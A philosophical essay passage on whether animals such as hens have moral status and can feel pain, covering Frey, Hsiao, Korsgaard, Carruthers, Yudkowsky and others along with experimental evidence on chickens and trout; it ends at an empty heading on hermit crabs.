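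In a passage from the book reprinted in Animal Ethics' *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), Frey insists that animals can suffer and so must be conscious. He says they lack the "reflective awareness" by which we see our experiences and acts as our own. He also denies having claimed that factory farming causes no suffering.

This concession makes his conclusion about interests hard to accept. If the hen's hunger feels bad and she struggles to end it, she has an interest in its ending, whether or not she can believe that a sentence is true. A baby crying for milk has no language either, and few people would deny that the baby wants the milk. Frey's concession also leaves a reason not to hurt animals. He was a utilitarian, and a utilitarian can count suffering as bad without showing that the sufferer has rights or interests.

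### Hsiao and Hanna: when pain matters morally

Timothy Hsiao's *In Defense of Eating Meat* (2015) is a more recent argument for the rival view. Hsiao accepts that pain harms animals but denies that it harms them in a moral sense. He argues that people harm a flower by cutting it, bacteria by using an antibiotic and a computer by infecting it with a virus, but none of these is necessarily a moral harm. He thinks consciousness only gives a being more ways for its life to go badly. In his view, anyone who says that harm to conscious beings matters morally and harm to flowers doesn't must explain the difference, and an appeal to intuition isn't enough.

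Hsiao treats moral status as membership of a community. He holds that a community's purpose determines who can belong, as a university's purpose determines whom it admits. In his view, the purpose of morality is to guide free action in pursuit of a good life, so a member must be able to understand what is good, deliberate about it and choose it. Animals can't do these things, he argues, so they have no moral status, and the interests of members come before theirs. He concludes that people may eat meat for nutrition even if they could nourish themselves without it.

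Puryear, in *Sentience, Rationality, and Moral Status*, grants nearly every step of Hsiao's argument but rejects its starting point, that morality is only about pursuing a good life. Puryear argues that morality is also about how we treat others, and that a being might be wronged without being able to pursue anything in Hsiao's sense. If we start instead from the premise that morality concerns suffering, an argument of the same form gives moral status to every being that can suffer. So Hsiao's argument excludes the hen only because he has already described morality as something for rational agents.

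Puryear also answers the comparison with flowers and computers. Water matters *for* a plant, which needs it to do well, but not *to* the plant, which has no preferences. Grain matters to the hen. This gives Hsiao a relevant difference between hens and flowers, although he could still ask why it matters morally. Puryear replies that anyone who causes pain out of malice or callous indifference wrongs the one who feels it, and he is inclined to think this is too basic to prove. Hsiao would call that an intuition, but his own claim about the purpose of morality is no easier to prove, and fewer people believe it.

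Hsiao does allow indirect duties. He defines cruelty as causing suffering for its own sake, or more of it than a legitimate purpose requires, and he thinks it morally harms people. He can answer the case of Astrid by saying that we have duties to ourselves to develop a good character, so a cruel act degrades the person who does it even if it never affects anyone else. But Puryear points out that Hsiao has granted, for the sake of argument, that people don't need meat for nutrition. The suffering of animals raised for meat is then more than nutrition requires, so it is cruel by Hsiao's own definition. Hsiao could reply that the purpose is eating meat, not just being nourished. But if people can describe their purposes so narrowly, the keeper could say that her purpose is to produce eggs on half the usual feed, and the hunger this requires would not be cruel, however severe.

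In *Not All Animals Are Equal*, the philosopher Robert Hanna (2025) distinguishes pain from suffering. He thinks that suffering, rather than pain as such, has basic moral significance. He points out that marathon runners, women in natural childbirth and monks who whip themselves are often in intense pain but rarely suffer. On his account, suffering requires a self-conscious awareness or belief that something is deeply wrong with oneself, one's relationships or one's place in the world. A hen probably can't have such a thought, so her broken bone would cause her pain but not suffering.

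Hanna's examples mostly concern people who have accepted their pain for the sake of something they value. They show that reflection can make pain easier to bear, but not that pain without reflection is harmless. The hen has no such purpose to help her bear it. According to Against Professional Philosophy's *The Ark of Ends* (2025), animals also have kinds of distress that are more than bodily pain, such as fear and separation anxiety. A coyote in a leghold trap feels pain from its crushed leg and is also keenly aware that it can't get away. If this is right, the coyote has at least some awareness that things are going badly for it, even if it couldn't form the belief that Hanna requires.

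### The species-overlap argument

Later writers have developed Bentham's comparison of the horse and the baby into an argument against every view that makes reason or self-consciousness necessary. It concerns three claims:

1. We owe direct duties to all humans.
2. We owe direct duties to no other animals.
3. Only a being's mental capacities determine whether we owe it direct duties.

Many people are drawn to the claims that we owe direct duties to all humans, that we owe none to animals, and that only mental capacities determine whom we owe them to. These claims cannot all be true. Newborns, people with advanced dementia and some people born with severe cognitive impairments can feel but can't reason, make agreements or reflect on their lives. If we owe these people direct duties, and only mental capacities matter, then some mental capacity they have must be enough, and we must also owe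 direct duties to the animals that share it.

Philosophers usually call this the argument from marginal cases, a name many dislike because it suggests the people concerned are only marginally human. The argument also raises a question about humans who have never been conscious, such as babies born without the higher brain. But it doesn't depend on these cases, because the three claims conflict even if the first covers only humans who can feel.

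The argument does not prove that we owe the hen anything. Someone can consistently keep the second claim by giving up one of the others or by showing that all humans have some capacity that no animal has. But each of these replies has a drawback.

### Potential and species membership

If moral status requires only the potential to reason, babies have it because they will normally learn to reason, and hens don't because they never will.

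The usual objection is that potential doesn't give a being the rights that go with what it may become. A potential president of the United States has no claim to command the army. Defenders reply that potential often does affect how we should treat people. We give extra lessons to children who could become fine musicians, and we would wrong a child if we didn't prepare her to vote as an adult. But these examples assume that the child already counts. Her potential explains why music lessons would benefit her and not a hen, but it doesn't explain why benefits to her matter.

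Even if the potential to reason were enough, it would not protect all humans. A baby with a fatal disease may die before learning to reason, and some people have severe, permanent cognitive impairments. Many versions of the view also give early fetuses full moral status, which some people welcome and others see as a reason to reject the view.

Cohen holds that humans whose disabilities prevent them from making moral judgments still have rights because they belong to a kind of being that can make them. He says the capacity for moral judgment is not a test to give humans one by one. Yet, as Nobis points out, Cohen's own remarks about what holders of rights must be able to understand strongly suggest that rights depend on the individual's abilities. Cohen therefore needs a reason to credit a person with an ability that only other members of the kind have.

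Hsiao argues that every human naturally has a "root capacity" for reason, even a person with a severe and permanent impairment, in whom something prevents it from developing. People who are asleep, or who will take weeks to recover from concussion, can't reason at the time but keep their moral status. In each case, he says, we look past the missing ability to a deeper capacity that remains. He thinks it would be arbitrary to stop at any point before the deepest one, which is the root capacity.

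Puryear gives the example of a human born without eyes. Sight belongs to human nature as much as reason does, so Hsiao should say that this person has a root capacity to see, which is hard to believe. A simpler explanation of the sleeper and the patient with concussion is also available, which is that their brains can still support reasoning, or will be able to when they recover. Hsiao answers that his case against animals doesn't depend on root capacities, since animals lack the capacity for reason at every level. This is true, but without root capacities his theory would no longer protect all humans, which Puryear rightly counts as a serious objection to it.

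Any appeal to species faces a further problem. Being human depends on biological facts such as parentage and DNA, but the human species seems morally special because its members can usually reason and care about things. It is unclear why an individual who lacks these abilities should get moral status from others who have them. McMahan imagines Superchimps, chimpanzees with enhanced minds. If they came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would change, and on this view ordinary chimpanzees would gain moral status even though they themselves had not changed.

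Defenders could reply that species does matter when we judge misfortune, because a human who can't reason lacks an ability that is normal for her species and a hen does not. This may give us special reasons to help the human, for example with therapy and support, but it does not explain why a broken bone should matter in a human and not at all in a hen.

### Relationships and social stability

Another reply is that relationships matter as well as mental capacities. Parents have special duties to their children, and perhaps all humans have special duties to one another as members of one community. But if this were the whole explanation, a visiting Martian would have no reason to spare a human baby, and we normally think that anyone able to recognise moral claims has such a reason. Relationships are also poor grounds for excluding animals, because many animals live in human communities, and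 the keeper has a closer relationship with her hen than with most human strangers.

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum tried to avoid these problems by combining relationships with capacities. A beginner who slowly picks out notes under a teacher's guidance is already playing the piano in an incomplete way. Similarly, a baby who learns to smile when her father smiles is following a rule in an incomplete way, because he is bringing her up to be a person who can reason. They think that many children with severe impairments can do this too, since a carer can reasonably treat the development of reason as part of a good human life, whereas a dog can have an excellent life without it. If the argument works, it explains why a baby has higher moral status than a dog with similar abilities, but it does not show that the dog has none.

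Carruthers argues that, to keep the peace, rational agents agreeing on rules would give every human the same basic rights. They need rules that people can follow without being brainwashed, and they know that people love their babies and ageing parents as deeply as they care about anything. If the state could kill senile people for their organs and compensate their relatives, many families would resist with violence.

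One objection is that some societies have survived despite abandoning weak newborns or leaving the old to die. Carruthers replies that religious or traditional beliefs made these practices acceptable, and that modern people expect to be able to question such beliefs. He adds that these societies were often close to starvation, and that they usually withdrew help from people rather than killing them. He doubts that people in all cultures become attached to pets, and he thinks these attachments are rarely as deep as those to relatives. He says that animal activists who turn to violence act on moral beliefs, which can't be used to settle what the agreement should include.

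This reply gives a contractualist a reason to treat humans and animals differently, but the reason depends on other people's attachments. It protects a newborn because other people would fight for newborns, and it protects one whom nobody loves only because the rule is general. Carruthers says that this doesn't make babies second-class members of the moral community, since they end up with the same basic rights. But if attachment can secure moral standing, the exclusion of animals depends on how attached people happen to be to them. If all humans naturally loved dogs as much as their own children, his argument would give dogs moral standing, although dogs themselves would be no different.

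### Accepting that some humans lack status

The remaining option is to give up the claim that we owe direct duties to all humans. Some philosophers would do this in theory but still treat every human as having full moral status in practice. A simple rule that covers everyone is hard to misapply, and a rule based on ability might lead people to mistreat those who do qualify. Anyone might also become cognitively impaired one day and need the rule. These are good reasons, but they concern the safety of other people, so they don't imply that somebody who tortured an impaired child in secret would wrong the child.

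In *Moral community and animal research in medicine*, Frey (1997) set aside talk of rights and argued that the value of a life depends on its quality, which depends on how rich the life is. He concluded that if experimenters must choose between a human with a low quality of life and an animal with a higher one, consistency requires them to use the human. By this stage he was ranking human and animal lives on the same scale, so an animal's life could count for more than a human's.

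One can consistently deny that we owe anything to humans who cannot reason. But most people are far more certain that tormenting a baby is wrong, and wrongs the baby, than they are of any theory about reason. If they want to keep that conviction, they can say that the capacity to feel is enough for moral consideration. This accounts for the baby and the person with dementia without relying on root capacities or predictions about riots. They can still say that humans have some extra protection because of their species or relationships, but they no longer have a reason to give the hen no protection.

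### Wood and Korsgaard

Some Kantians have tried to avoid these consequences while keeping the idea that morality comes from reason. Allen Wood agrees with Kant that rational nature is what deserves respect, but he thinks we can respect it in beings that don't fully possess it, such as those that could develop it, once had it, have part of it or have the conditions it requires, which he calls the "infrastructure of rational nature". On this view, babies, people with dementia and many animals matter directly. A hen that wants grain and looks for it, for example, has some of the capacities the keeper uses to plan her dinner.

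Critics object that Wood's view seems to put animals on a par with human adults. Taken literally, it also covers too much, since a working liver is also a condition of human reasoning. Its explanation of why the hen's hunger matters is strange too. On this view, her hunger matters because the ability to feel it is part of the groundwork for reasoning, which she will never do, but it seems to matter because it is bad for her.

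Korsgaard's revision avoids this problem because it begins with the demands that people make. She thinks Kant noticed only half of what the keeper commits herself to when she demands that others respect her dinner. The keeper makes the demand as a rational being who can lay down laws for herself and others. But she also asks them to treat something as absolutely good just because it is good for her, and so she claims importance as a being whose life can go well or badly. The hen is such a being too, so if this gives the keeper a claim on others, she can't consistently deny that it gives the hen a claim on her.

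Korsgaard accepts that the hen can't join in making laws and owes us nothing in return, so our relations with animals will differ from those with people. But she points out that much of what we ask of one another, such as not being hurt, comes from needs we share with other animals. People can recognise obligations because they can reason, but on her view those obligations also protect beings that can't recognise any.

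Korsgaard's conclusion is in one way stronger than Bentham's. She thinks that an animal's pain matters because it matters to the animal, and that the animal itself has value. She therefore rejects painful or fatal experiments on animals even when they would produce cures for people, whereas a utilitarian could accept them if the benefits were large enough. Cohen, who also draws on Kant, wanted more such experiments.

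A traditional Kantian can reply that the keeper's claim rests on her being a rational agent whose life can go well or badly, and not just on her having a life that can go well or badly. She could then consistently ignore the hen. Korsgaard's argument depends on whether this accurately describes what we claim when we are hungry or in pain. The keeper can test this by supposing that an illness will destroy her ability to reason but leave her able to feel hunger, and asking whether other people would then be free to let her starve. If she thinks they would still owe her food, her claim never depended on her reason.

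## Whether a being must be able to reflect in order to feel pain

The arguments on the hen's behalf so far, including Korsgaard's, assume that her hunger feels like something to her. The keeper claims that a being feels only the states it can notice in itself, which challenges the first step of the argument from suffering. She can agree that the hen detects the break in her bone, wants grain and struggles when somebody grips her wing, and still hold that the hen feels none of it.

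Philosophers call a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A toothache is phenomenally conscious, and digesting lunch presumably is not. On the keeper's view, the hen's pain is not phenomenally conscious either, even though it guides what she does.

### Seeing without noticing

The usual example is a driver on a familiar road who is busy planning a speech. When she gets home she can't recall the last few miles, yet she slowed for a cyclist and stopped at a red light, so she must have seen both. Carruthers, in *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), puts her perceptions in the same class as those of sleepwalkers and people with blindsight.

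Blindsight can follow damage to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2025) describes how his supervisor, Larry Weiskrantz, tested a patient known as DB. An operation on the left side of DB's brain had apparently left him blind to everything on his right. When Weiskrantz asked him to guess what was there, DB surprised himself by guessing the position and shape of objects correctly.

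Higher-order theories try to explain what such perceptions lack. The driver's perception of the red light is about the road. When she is paying attention, she can also have a thought about that perception, such as "I am seeing a red light". This is a higher-order thought because it is about another of her mental states. According to these theories, a perception, pain or desire feels like something only if its owner has such a thought about it or, on looser versions, could readily have one. The looser versions are easier to believe, since nobody thinks "I am in pain" continuously through a toothache.

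To have such a thought, a being must be able to classify its own state as a state of mind. To think that it is seeing a traffic light, for example, it needs some idea of seeing as well as of traffic lights. Carruthers wrote that researchers still disagreed about whether apes could do this, but generally agreed that cats, dogs, sheep and pigs could not. He concluded that animals, except perhaps the great apes, are always in the driver's condition, having pains and desires but feeling none of them.

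Carruthers admits that his view conflicts with common sense, but he thinks he can explain why. He argues that when we imagine the world from a cat's position, we can only imagine conscious experiences, so we would credit the cat with feelings whether or not it had any. This is a good reason not to rely on imagining ourselves as cats, but it doesn't weaken other evidence that cats feel pain, such as how their nerves work and how they behave when injured.

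The example of the driver is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. She may have consciously seen the red light and forgotten it within seconds, as people forget most of what they see. The example also differs from animal hunger, because the driver missed the light while thinking about something else, whereas a hungry hen in front of an empty trough is probably attending to little besides its hunger.

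Blindsight gives better evidence of perception without sensation, but it doesn't show that the sensation is missing for lack of reflection. The patient DB could reflect on his own mind as well as anybody. He had lost part of his visual cortex, and that loss alone might explain why he had no visual sensations in his blind field. A higher-order theorist can answer that the damage made his perceptions there unavailable to his thoughts.

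This answer is harder to give for TN, a patient whom Humphrey helped to examine. Two strokes had destroyed TN's visual cortex on both sides, and he said he had no visual sensations. He could still find his way through a room full of obstacles and recognise facial expressions. Unlike earlier patients, he was aware of what he perceived and commented on it without prompting. If his perceptions were available to his thoughts but felt like nothing, then being available to thought is not enough to produce feeling. But TN is a single case, and he may have been aware of the obstacles without being aware of seeing them. Reflection could also be necessary for feeling even if it is not enough to produce it.

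### Harm as thwarted desire

In *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers tentatively argued that sympathy for animals is misplaced if they feel nothing. He imagined Penelope, who is never conscious of the pains in her legs. The pains make her rub the sore place and sometimes scream, but they don't bother her, and he suggested they give nobody a reason to feel sorry for her.

By 1999 he had decided that this example was misleading, because people regard only their conscious desires as their own. An unconscious wish to be rid of a pain would seem to Penelope to belong to somebody else, so she is no better able than an onlooker to say whether frustrating it harms her.

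Carruthers then offered a new account of why pain is bad. A pure masochist welcomes the sensation of pain for its own sake, at least in some settings, and would not want it removed even if everything else stayed the same. If such a person is possible, the sensation itself can't be what makes pain bad. Carruthers argues that pain harms most of us because we have it while strongly wanting not to. On this account, the basic kind of mental harm is a thwarted desire.

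Carruthers doesn't count every thwarted desire as a harm. He imagines a woman who commissions a public statue of her late husband and then, like Astrid, leaves Earth for good with no means of hearing news. Lightning destroys the statue, but she never finds out, and Carruthers thinks the loss doesn't harm her. So a thwarted desire must affect her in some way to harm her. She may have to feel the frustration, or it may be enough for her to believe that she hasn't got what she wanted.

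If belief is enough, animals can be harmed without feeling anything. The hen wants to eat and is aware that she isn't eating. This counts as frustration even if she doesn't think about her desire, just as she can be surprised to find a trough empty without thinking about her belief that it would be full.

To test whether belief is enough, Carruthers imagines a man called Phenumb, who sees, hears and talks as we do but feels no satisfaction when he succeeds or disappointment when he fails. He still has goals, and he can say which of them matter most to him. If he begs for help with a project he can't finish alone, Carruthers thinks we should feel some impulse to help, even though we know he won't feel satisfied if he succeeds.

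Unlike a hen, Phenumb knows what his desires are and can rank them. Carruthers addresses this difference with the case of Mary, who is trying to give up smoking. She badly wants a cigarette but also wishes not to get one. We can sympathise with her craving even though on reflection she wants it to go unsatisfied. So he thinks our sympathy must be for the simple frustrated desire, which an animal can have too.

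But Phenumb and Mary both feel some things. Phenumb's toothaches can hurt, and Mary's craving is presumably unpleasant. We may sympathise with them partly because they are conscious, and if so, we can't infer from these examples what to think about a creature that has no experiences. Carruthers might be right about such a creature, but the examples don't give people who find it hard to pity an unfelt frustration a strong reason to change their minds.

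If he is right, the keeper gains little from denying that the hen has feelings, because she still wants grain and knows that she has none. Hunger fits the account better than pain does, because a hungry animal wants something outside its body, while a hen with a broken bone wants something in her own wing to stop. She need not think of it as a mental state, but she must at least register that it is still going on.

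Carruthers (2004), in *Suffering without Subjectivity*, argues that suffering can occur without phenomenal consciousness, contrary to the usual view, so animals may suffer and merit sympathy even if there is nothing it is like to be them. This brings him close to Kammerer's proposal to base animal ethics on desires. But Carruthers claims only that sympathy for animals makes sense, not that morality requires it. On whether morality requires it, he referred readers in 1999 to his contractualist theory for a mostly negative answer.

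### Feeling a pain and minding it

Carruthers also had medical evidence, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the sensation of pain is not what makes pain bad. People given certain types of morphine report that their pain feels exactly as it did before but that they no longer care about it. The patients with pain asymbolia whom Dung mentions describe something similar.

Carruthers explains the effect of morphine in terms of two nerve pathways, which match the two systems that DeGrazia describes. Some types of morphine suppress the slower, older pathway, which runs mainly to the limbic system and seems to produce the aversion. The faster pathway, which runs to several areas of the cortex, keeps working. This picture is simplified and dates from the 1980s, but it makes sense of what the patients say.

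This does not show that harm consists in an unfelt frustration. The drug may have removed the unpleasantness of the pain, which is itself a feeling, and left the rest of the sensation. In that case the remaining sensation is harmless, but the harm of pain could still lie in the felt unpleasantness.

Patients on morphine can still reflect on their pain, since they compare it with how it felt before the drug, but they have lost their aversion to it. Reflection is therefore not enough to make a pain bad. The aversion seems to depend on older parts of the brain. Other animals are more likely to share those parts with us than the ability to examine their own minds.

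Still, this doesn't show that aversion without reflection feels bad. To show that, we would need people who minded a pain they were unable to notice. Anyone who reports a pain has noticed it, so human testimony can't provide the case either side most needs.

### Yudkowsky's inner listener

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, holds a particularly demanding version of the view that feeling requires reflection. In a 2014 Facebook debate, he said that "certain types of reflectivity are critical" for a creature to have any experience at all. On his view, a pig has processes like the ones behind our own emotions but lacks the "reflective self-awareness that creates someone to listen", so it feels no pain, not even a simpler kind than ours. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, a hostile essay from 2023, quotes the debate at length.

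Yudkowsky accepts consequences that most people would take as a refutation of his view. He said it would not much surprise him if the average child developed an inner listener at six. *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, includes his remark that he would be "truly shocked" to find a newborn baby sentient. It also includes his remark that he takes seriously the possibility that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is, though he doesn't think it the most likely one.

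In a reply to that post, his colleague Nate Soares reconstructs the reasoning behind these claims. Yudkowsky starts from the observable fact that people talk about their experiences and asks what process in the brain makes them do it. Someone who understood the process could list its parts and check whether a chicken's brain has them. Soares compares this to understanding how gears could turn the hands of a watch, then opening the watch and seeing gears.

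Looking for the causes of people's talk about experience is a reasonable way to approach a confusing subject, but it is likely to make reflection look more important than it is. Nobody can talk about their experiences without some way of monitoring them, so the search will find reflection whether or not feeling depends on it. Soares allows that a conscious being might not make the claims humans make about experience, so the case against chickens being conscious must rest on the particular parts they lack. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky had not published his list of those parts.

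David Pearce, a philosopher who joined the 2014 debate, objected that some of our most intense experiences come when reflection fails. A person fleeing a fire in a crowded cinema may be too panicked to think about her own state of mind, but the panic is still dreadful. Yudkowsky could say that she keeps some faint sense that this is happening to her. But if that is enough, many animals may have it too. DeGrazia thinks that any creature aware of itself as the subject of bodily feelings ordinarily notices them. If more is needed, the view excludes hens, babies and perhaps the woman in the cinema. Its defenders have to find a standard that she meets and hens don't, and explain why feeling should begin there.

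Rob Bensinger (2021), in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, gives different reasons for doubt, which he labels speculation. How much people suffer seems to depend on how they interpret what is happening to them, and hypnosis can help them manage pain. He also cites Barbara Finlay's idea that labour pains became worse in humans because a woman in obvious pain could expect help. He argues that if suffering depends on so much else in the mind, it may be a complicated capacity that evolved in few species.

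These points show that thought can make suffering better or worse, but there may still be suffering without it. Finlay did not claim that animals feel no pain. She would expect them to feel as much pain as helps them escape injury and keep still afterwards.

### Tomasik's reply

Brian Tomasik (2014), who writes about animal suffering, once held a view like Yudkowsky's. Before 2005 he thought animals weren't conscious because they had no language. Later he thought detecting damage didn't matter unless the animal reflected on it. He gave up this view in 2013 after reading comments by the researcher Carl Shulman.

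Tomasik thinks reflection seems essential because of how we look for consciousness. The psychologist Susan Blackmore compares asking "Am I conscious now?" to opening a fridge to see if the light is on. The light is always on when we look, but opening the door may be what turns it on. Similarly, we reflect on any feeling we examine, so we never observe a feeling without reflection. Yudkowsky could accept this and still hold that feelings don't exist when we aren't reflecting on them. Blackmore's comparison means that introspection can't be used as evidence that unnoticed feelings don't exist, but it doesn't tell us whether they do.

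He also argues that self-reflection comes in degrees. A short program can inspect one of its own variables and print an answer when asked whether seeing red feels like something, yet hardly anyone would call it conscious. Yudkowsky would agree that the program lacks much else that matters. But if the rest of the mind matters too, it is unclear why a rich mind with very little self-reflection should count for nothing.

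Tomasik also asks which kinds of thought about a mental state could make it felt. The philosopher David Rosenthal, who developed a higher-order theory, excludes thoughts that a person reaches by conscious inference. On his view, a patient's anger doesn't become conscious just because she works out in therapy that she must be angry. Tomasik finds the exclusion arbitrary, because the brain makes inferences all the time, for example when we read a misspelled word. But Rosenthal needs some restriction of this kind, because without one a scientist watching a fish's brain on a scanner might make the fish's states conscious by thinking about them.

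Shulman suggests that what matters may be the processes that guide action and learning, rather than our reflection on them. Suppose that sleeping in a certain place rewards someone in a way she never notices, and she comes to want strongly to sleep there. Shulman wouldn't call her desire a mistake just because she hadn't noticed the reward. This supports the idea that an unnoticed reward can matter, but a higher-order theorist can reply that her desire matters because a conscious person now has it.

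Tomasik compares unnoticed processes in our brains to invisible ghosts who suffer whenever we wear green hats. If we learned about the ghosts, we should change our hats, even though we could never feel their pain. The comparison is of limited help because the ghosts suffer by definition, while the dispute is about whether unnoticed processes involve any suffering.

Together, Tomasik's arguments make it hard to defend a sharp line at self-reflection, though he still treats it as one factor among several in judging how much a mind matters. A drawback of his view is that he finds no clear boundary among simpler systems either, and even a single nerve cell could count as making a very simple judgment that something is damaging the body.

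### Humphrey on sensation and the self

Humphrey also links feeling to the self, but he thinks felt sensations came first and created the self, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a self that listens makes experience possible. Humphrey uses "sentience" in the wide sense, for any sensation with a felt quality.

In Humphrey's account, early animals wriggled in acceptance or rejection when something stimulated the surface of their bodies. Later, an animal could find out what was happening to it by monitoring the commands for its own responses. When wriggling at everything was no longer useful, the commands went to a map of the body inside the brain instead. This created a loop between the parts of the brain that sense and the parts that act, and Humphrey thinks that activity circling in the loop eventually produced sensations that feel like something. Animals with such sensations began to matter to themselves,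 and to recognise that others did too. Humphrey says the story can be "only partly right" at best.

He suspects that felt sensation first appeared about 200 million years ago, in warm-blooded animals. Warmth let them live more independently, which made a strong sense of self useful. It also sped up their brains, because nerve cells conduct signals about 5 per cent faster for each extra degree Celsius. A rise from around 15 degrees to 37 or 40 would nearly triple their speed and make the loops easier to sustain. He therefore thinks that mammals and birds are sentient, but that frogs, lizards, lobsters and octopuses are not.

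Part of Humphrey's evidence comes from Helen, a monkey whose visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. She seemed blind, but after seven years with Humphrey she could run around obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor, using an evolutionarily old visual pathway through the midbrain. Frogs see through the same kind of pathway. Humphrey infers that frogs have no conscious experience of seeing, and probably none of pain.

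One monkey is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Helen couldn't say what she experienced, so the claim that she had no visual sensations rests on human patients with similar damage. Her midbrain was what remained of a larger visual system, whereas a frog's midbrain is the main visual system it evolved to use. Losing visual sensations also doesn't take away the ability to feel pain. Humphrey also treats some behaviours as evidence of sentience, such as seeking out sensations for pleasure and understanding what others feel, but an animal that does neither might still feel pain when injured.

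Even if Humphrey is right, the keeper can't use his theory, because hens are birds and Humphrey considers birds sentient. By a self, he means one that owns its sensations, and he does not require an animal to think about its own thoughts before it can feel.

He is less sure about newborn babies. The visual cortex keeps developing through the first six months of life, so he thinks newborns may have something like blindsight. He leaves open whether the same is true of pain, but thinks philosophers are too quick to dismiss the possibility. Yudkowsky doubts newborn sentience far more strongly, but would still be very averse to hurting a baby because the damage might make its later conscious life worse.

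Even someone who doubts that newborns feel pain can have a reason to want them anaesthetised for surgery. A trial comparing babies given more and less anaesthetic could show whether the drug reduced their physical stress reactions and helped them recover, and a clear benefit would justify using it. But the body can react to injury without any feeling, so a higher-order theorist could accept the result and still deny that the babies given less anaesthetic felt pain.

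## Evidence that animals feel pain and hunger

Even if the keeper accepts that feeling does not require reflection, she can still ask how anyone could know that the hen is in pain. The hen cannot tell her, and nociception alone could make the hen pull away when somebody touches the broken bone. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that a reflex cannot explain. A reflex is quick, stops soon after the stimulus does and depends little on what else the animal wants. Pain should have longer effects. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* argues that the function of pain is to change an animal's behaviour over time, so that a wound does less harm to its chances of surviving and breeding. If so, an animal in pain should tend the wound, avoid whatever caused it and take fewer risks while it heals.

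### Looking beyond reflexes

Guarding or tending a wound is one sign that an animal feels pain. In *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, the biologist Robert Elwood (2025) describes a 2008 experiment in which he and his colleagues brushed acid or caustic soda onto one antenna of glass prawns. The prawns flicked their tails, which is probably a reflex. They also groomed the treated antenna and rubbed it against the side of the tank, but they groomed and rubbed less if the researchers had numbed the antenna beforehand.

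If a drug that relieves pain in people also stops an animal limping, it is more likely that pain caused the limp. But a drug that makes an animal drowsy can also stop it rubbing a sore leg. The evidence is stronger if injured animals seek out a painkiller that healthy ones ignore, because drowsiness would not explain that difference.

Researchers also look for lasting changes in an animal's priorities and for motivational trade-offs, in which the animal weighs a harmful stimulus against something it wants. A simple reflex should occur at the same strength of stimulus regardless of what the animal would lose by responding. If an animal tolerates a stronger stimulus for a better reward, its nervous system must be comparing the two. Some scientists think that pleasure and pain evolved partly to provide a common scale for such comparisons.

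### The eight criteria

Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew these signs together for the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, through the consulting arm of the London School of Economics. Cephalopods include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and decapods include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The reviewers examined more than 300 studies and applied eight criteria:

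1. The animal has nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damaging stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Anaesthetics, painkillers or its own natural equivalents change how it responds to damaging stimuli.
5. It makes motivational trade-offs between a threat and a chance of reward.
6. It protects itself in flexible ways when it is injured or threatened.
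7. It learns by association, and does not merely get used to a stimulus or become more sensitive to it.
8. It shows that it values a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured.

The reviewers considered no single criterion conclusive, since an animal that feels nothing could easily have nociceptors, for example. For each group of animals, they stated how confident they were that it met each criterion. High or very high confidence on at least seven criteria counts as very strong evidence of sentience, on five as strong evidence, and on three as substantial evidence. Low confidence means that the research is thin or poor, not that the animal probably fails the criterion.

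The criteria don't all carry the same weight. The psychologist Nicola Clayton writes in her foreword to the review that behaviour showing that an injured animal values a painkiller would be convincing by itself, whereas simple associative learning might occur without sentience. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, an updated version of the cephalopod review, Schnell, Browning and colleagues explain that the list omits bodily stress responses because stress can occur without pain, and an animal can be in pain without showing it.

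### Lame chickens

Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, reach slaughter weight in about 40 days, and many go lame. Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, taught lame and sound birds from commercial flocks to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen, and then offered them both. The lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than the sound birds, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of drugged feed in its diet. In an earlier trial with different concentrations, lame birds also walked better the more of the drug they ate.

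The lame birds can't have eaten more of the drugged feed just because they liked its colour or taste, since the birds that weren't lame would presumably have liked it as much. The drugged feed seems to have given the lame birds something else they wanted, and the obvious candidate is relief from pain.

A test of walking speed also suggests that chickens feel pain. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, birds that weren't lame took about 11 seconds to complete an obstacle course, with or without the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without the drug and 18 seconds with it.

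However, carprofen also reduces inflammation, and *Thermal Nociceptive Threshold Testing Detects Altered Sensory Processing in Broiler Chickens* points out that this might help lame birds walk without relieving any pain. This objection is stronger against the obstacle course than against the choice of feed. Reduced swelling could speed up a bird that felt no pain, but it is harder to see why such a bird would come to prefer the feed with carprofen.

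Other results are less clear. In a later group test with obstacles, neither carprofen nor a similar drug made lame birds cross significantly faster or more often. Freire, Glatz and Hinch (2008) reported in *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens* that taking carprofen did not relieve pain in 80 young laying hens whose beaks had been partly cut off at one day old, a routine practice meant to reduce cannibalism. The trimmed beaks may have stopped hurting, or they may still have hurt in a way that carprofen doesn't relieve.

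### Trout with sore lips

In the early 2000s, the biologist Lynne Sneddon injected weak acid into the lips of rainbow trout. *Researchers are finding evidence that fish feel pain* (Emam and Patil, 2026) reports that the injected trout lost interest in their usual food, began rocking and rubbed their sore lips on the tank. After a dose of morphine, they mostly went back to normal.

The trout's rubbing alone might be a fixed response to an irritant. Their loss of interest in food suggests that the injection changed something else that mattered to them, although a sore mouth might simply have made feeding difficult. Morphine returned the trout to their usual behaviour, whereas a drug that only made them sluggish would just have stopped the rubbing and rocking.

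Sneddon's work also showed that trout have nociceptors in the lips, snout and skin. Other scientists recorded activity in the forebrains of trout and goldfish after harmful stimuli, so the signals travel beyond the spinal cord. These findings refute the old claim that fish lack the anatomy to detect harm, but sceptics still question whether fish feel anything when they detect it.

### Hermit crabs and their shells

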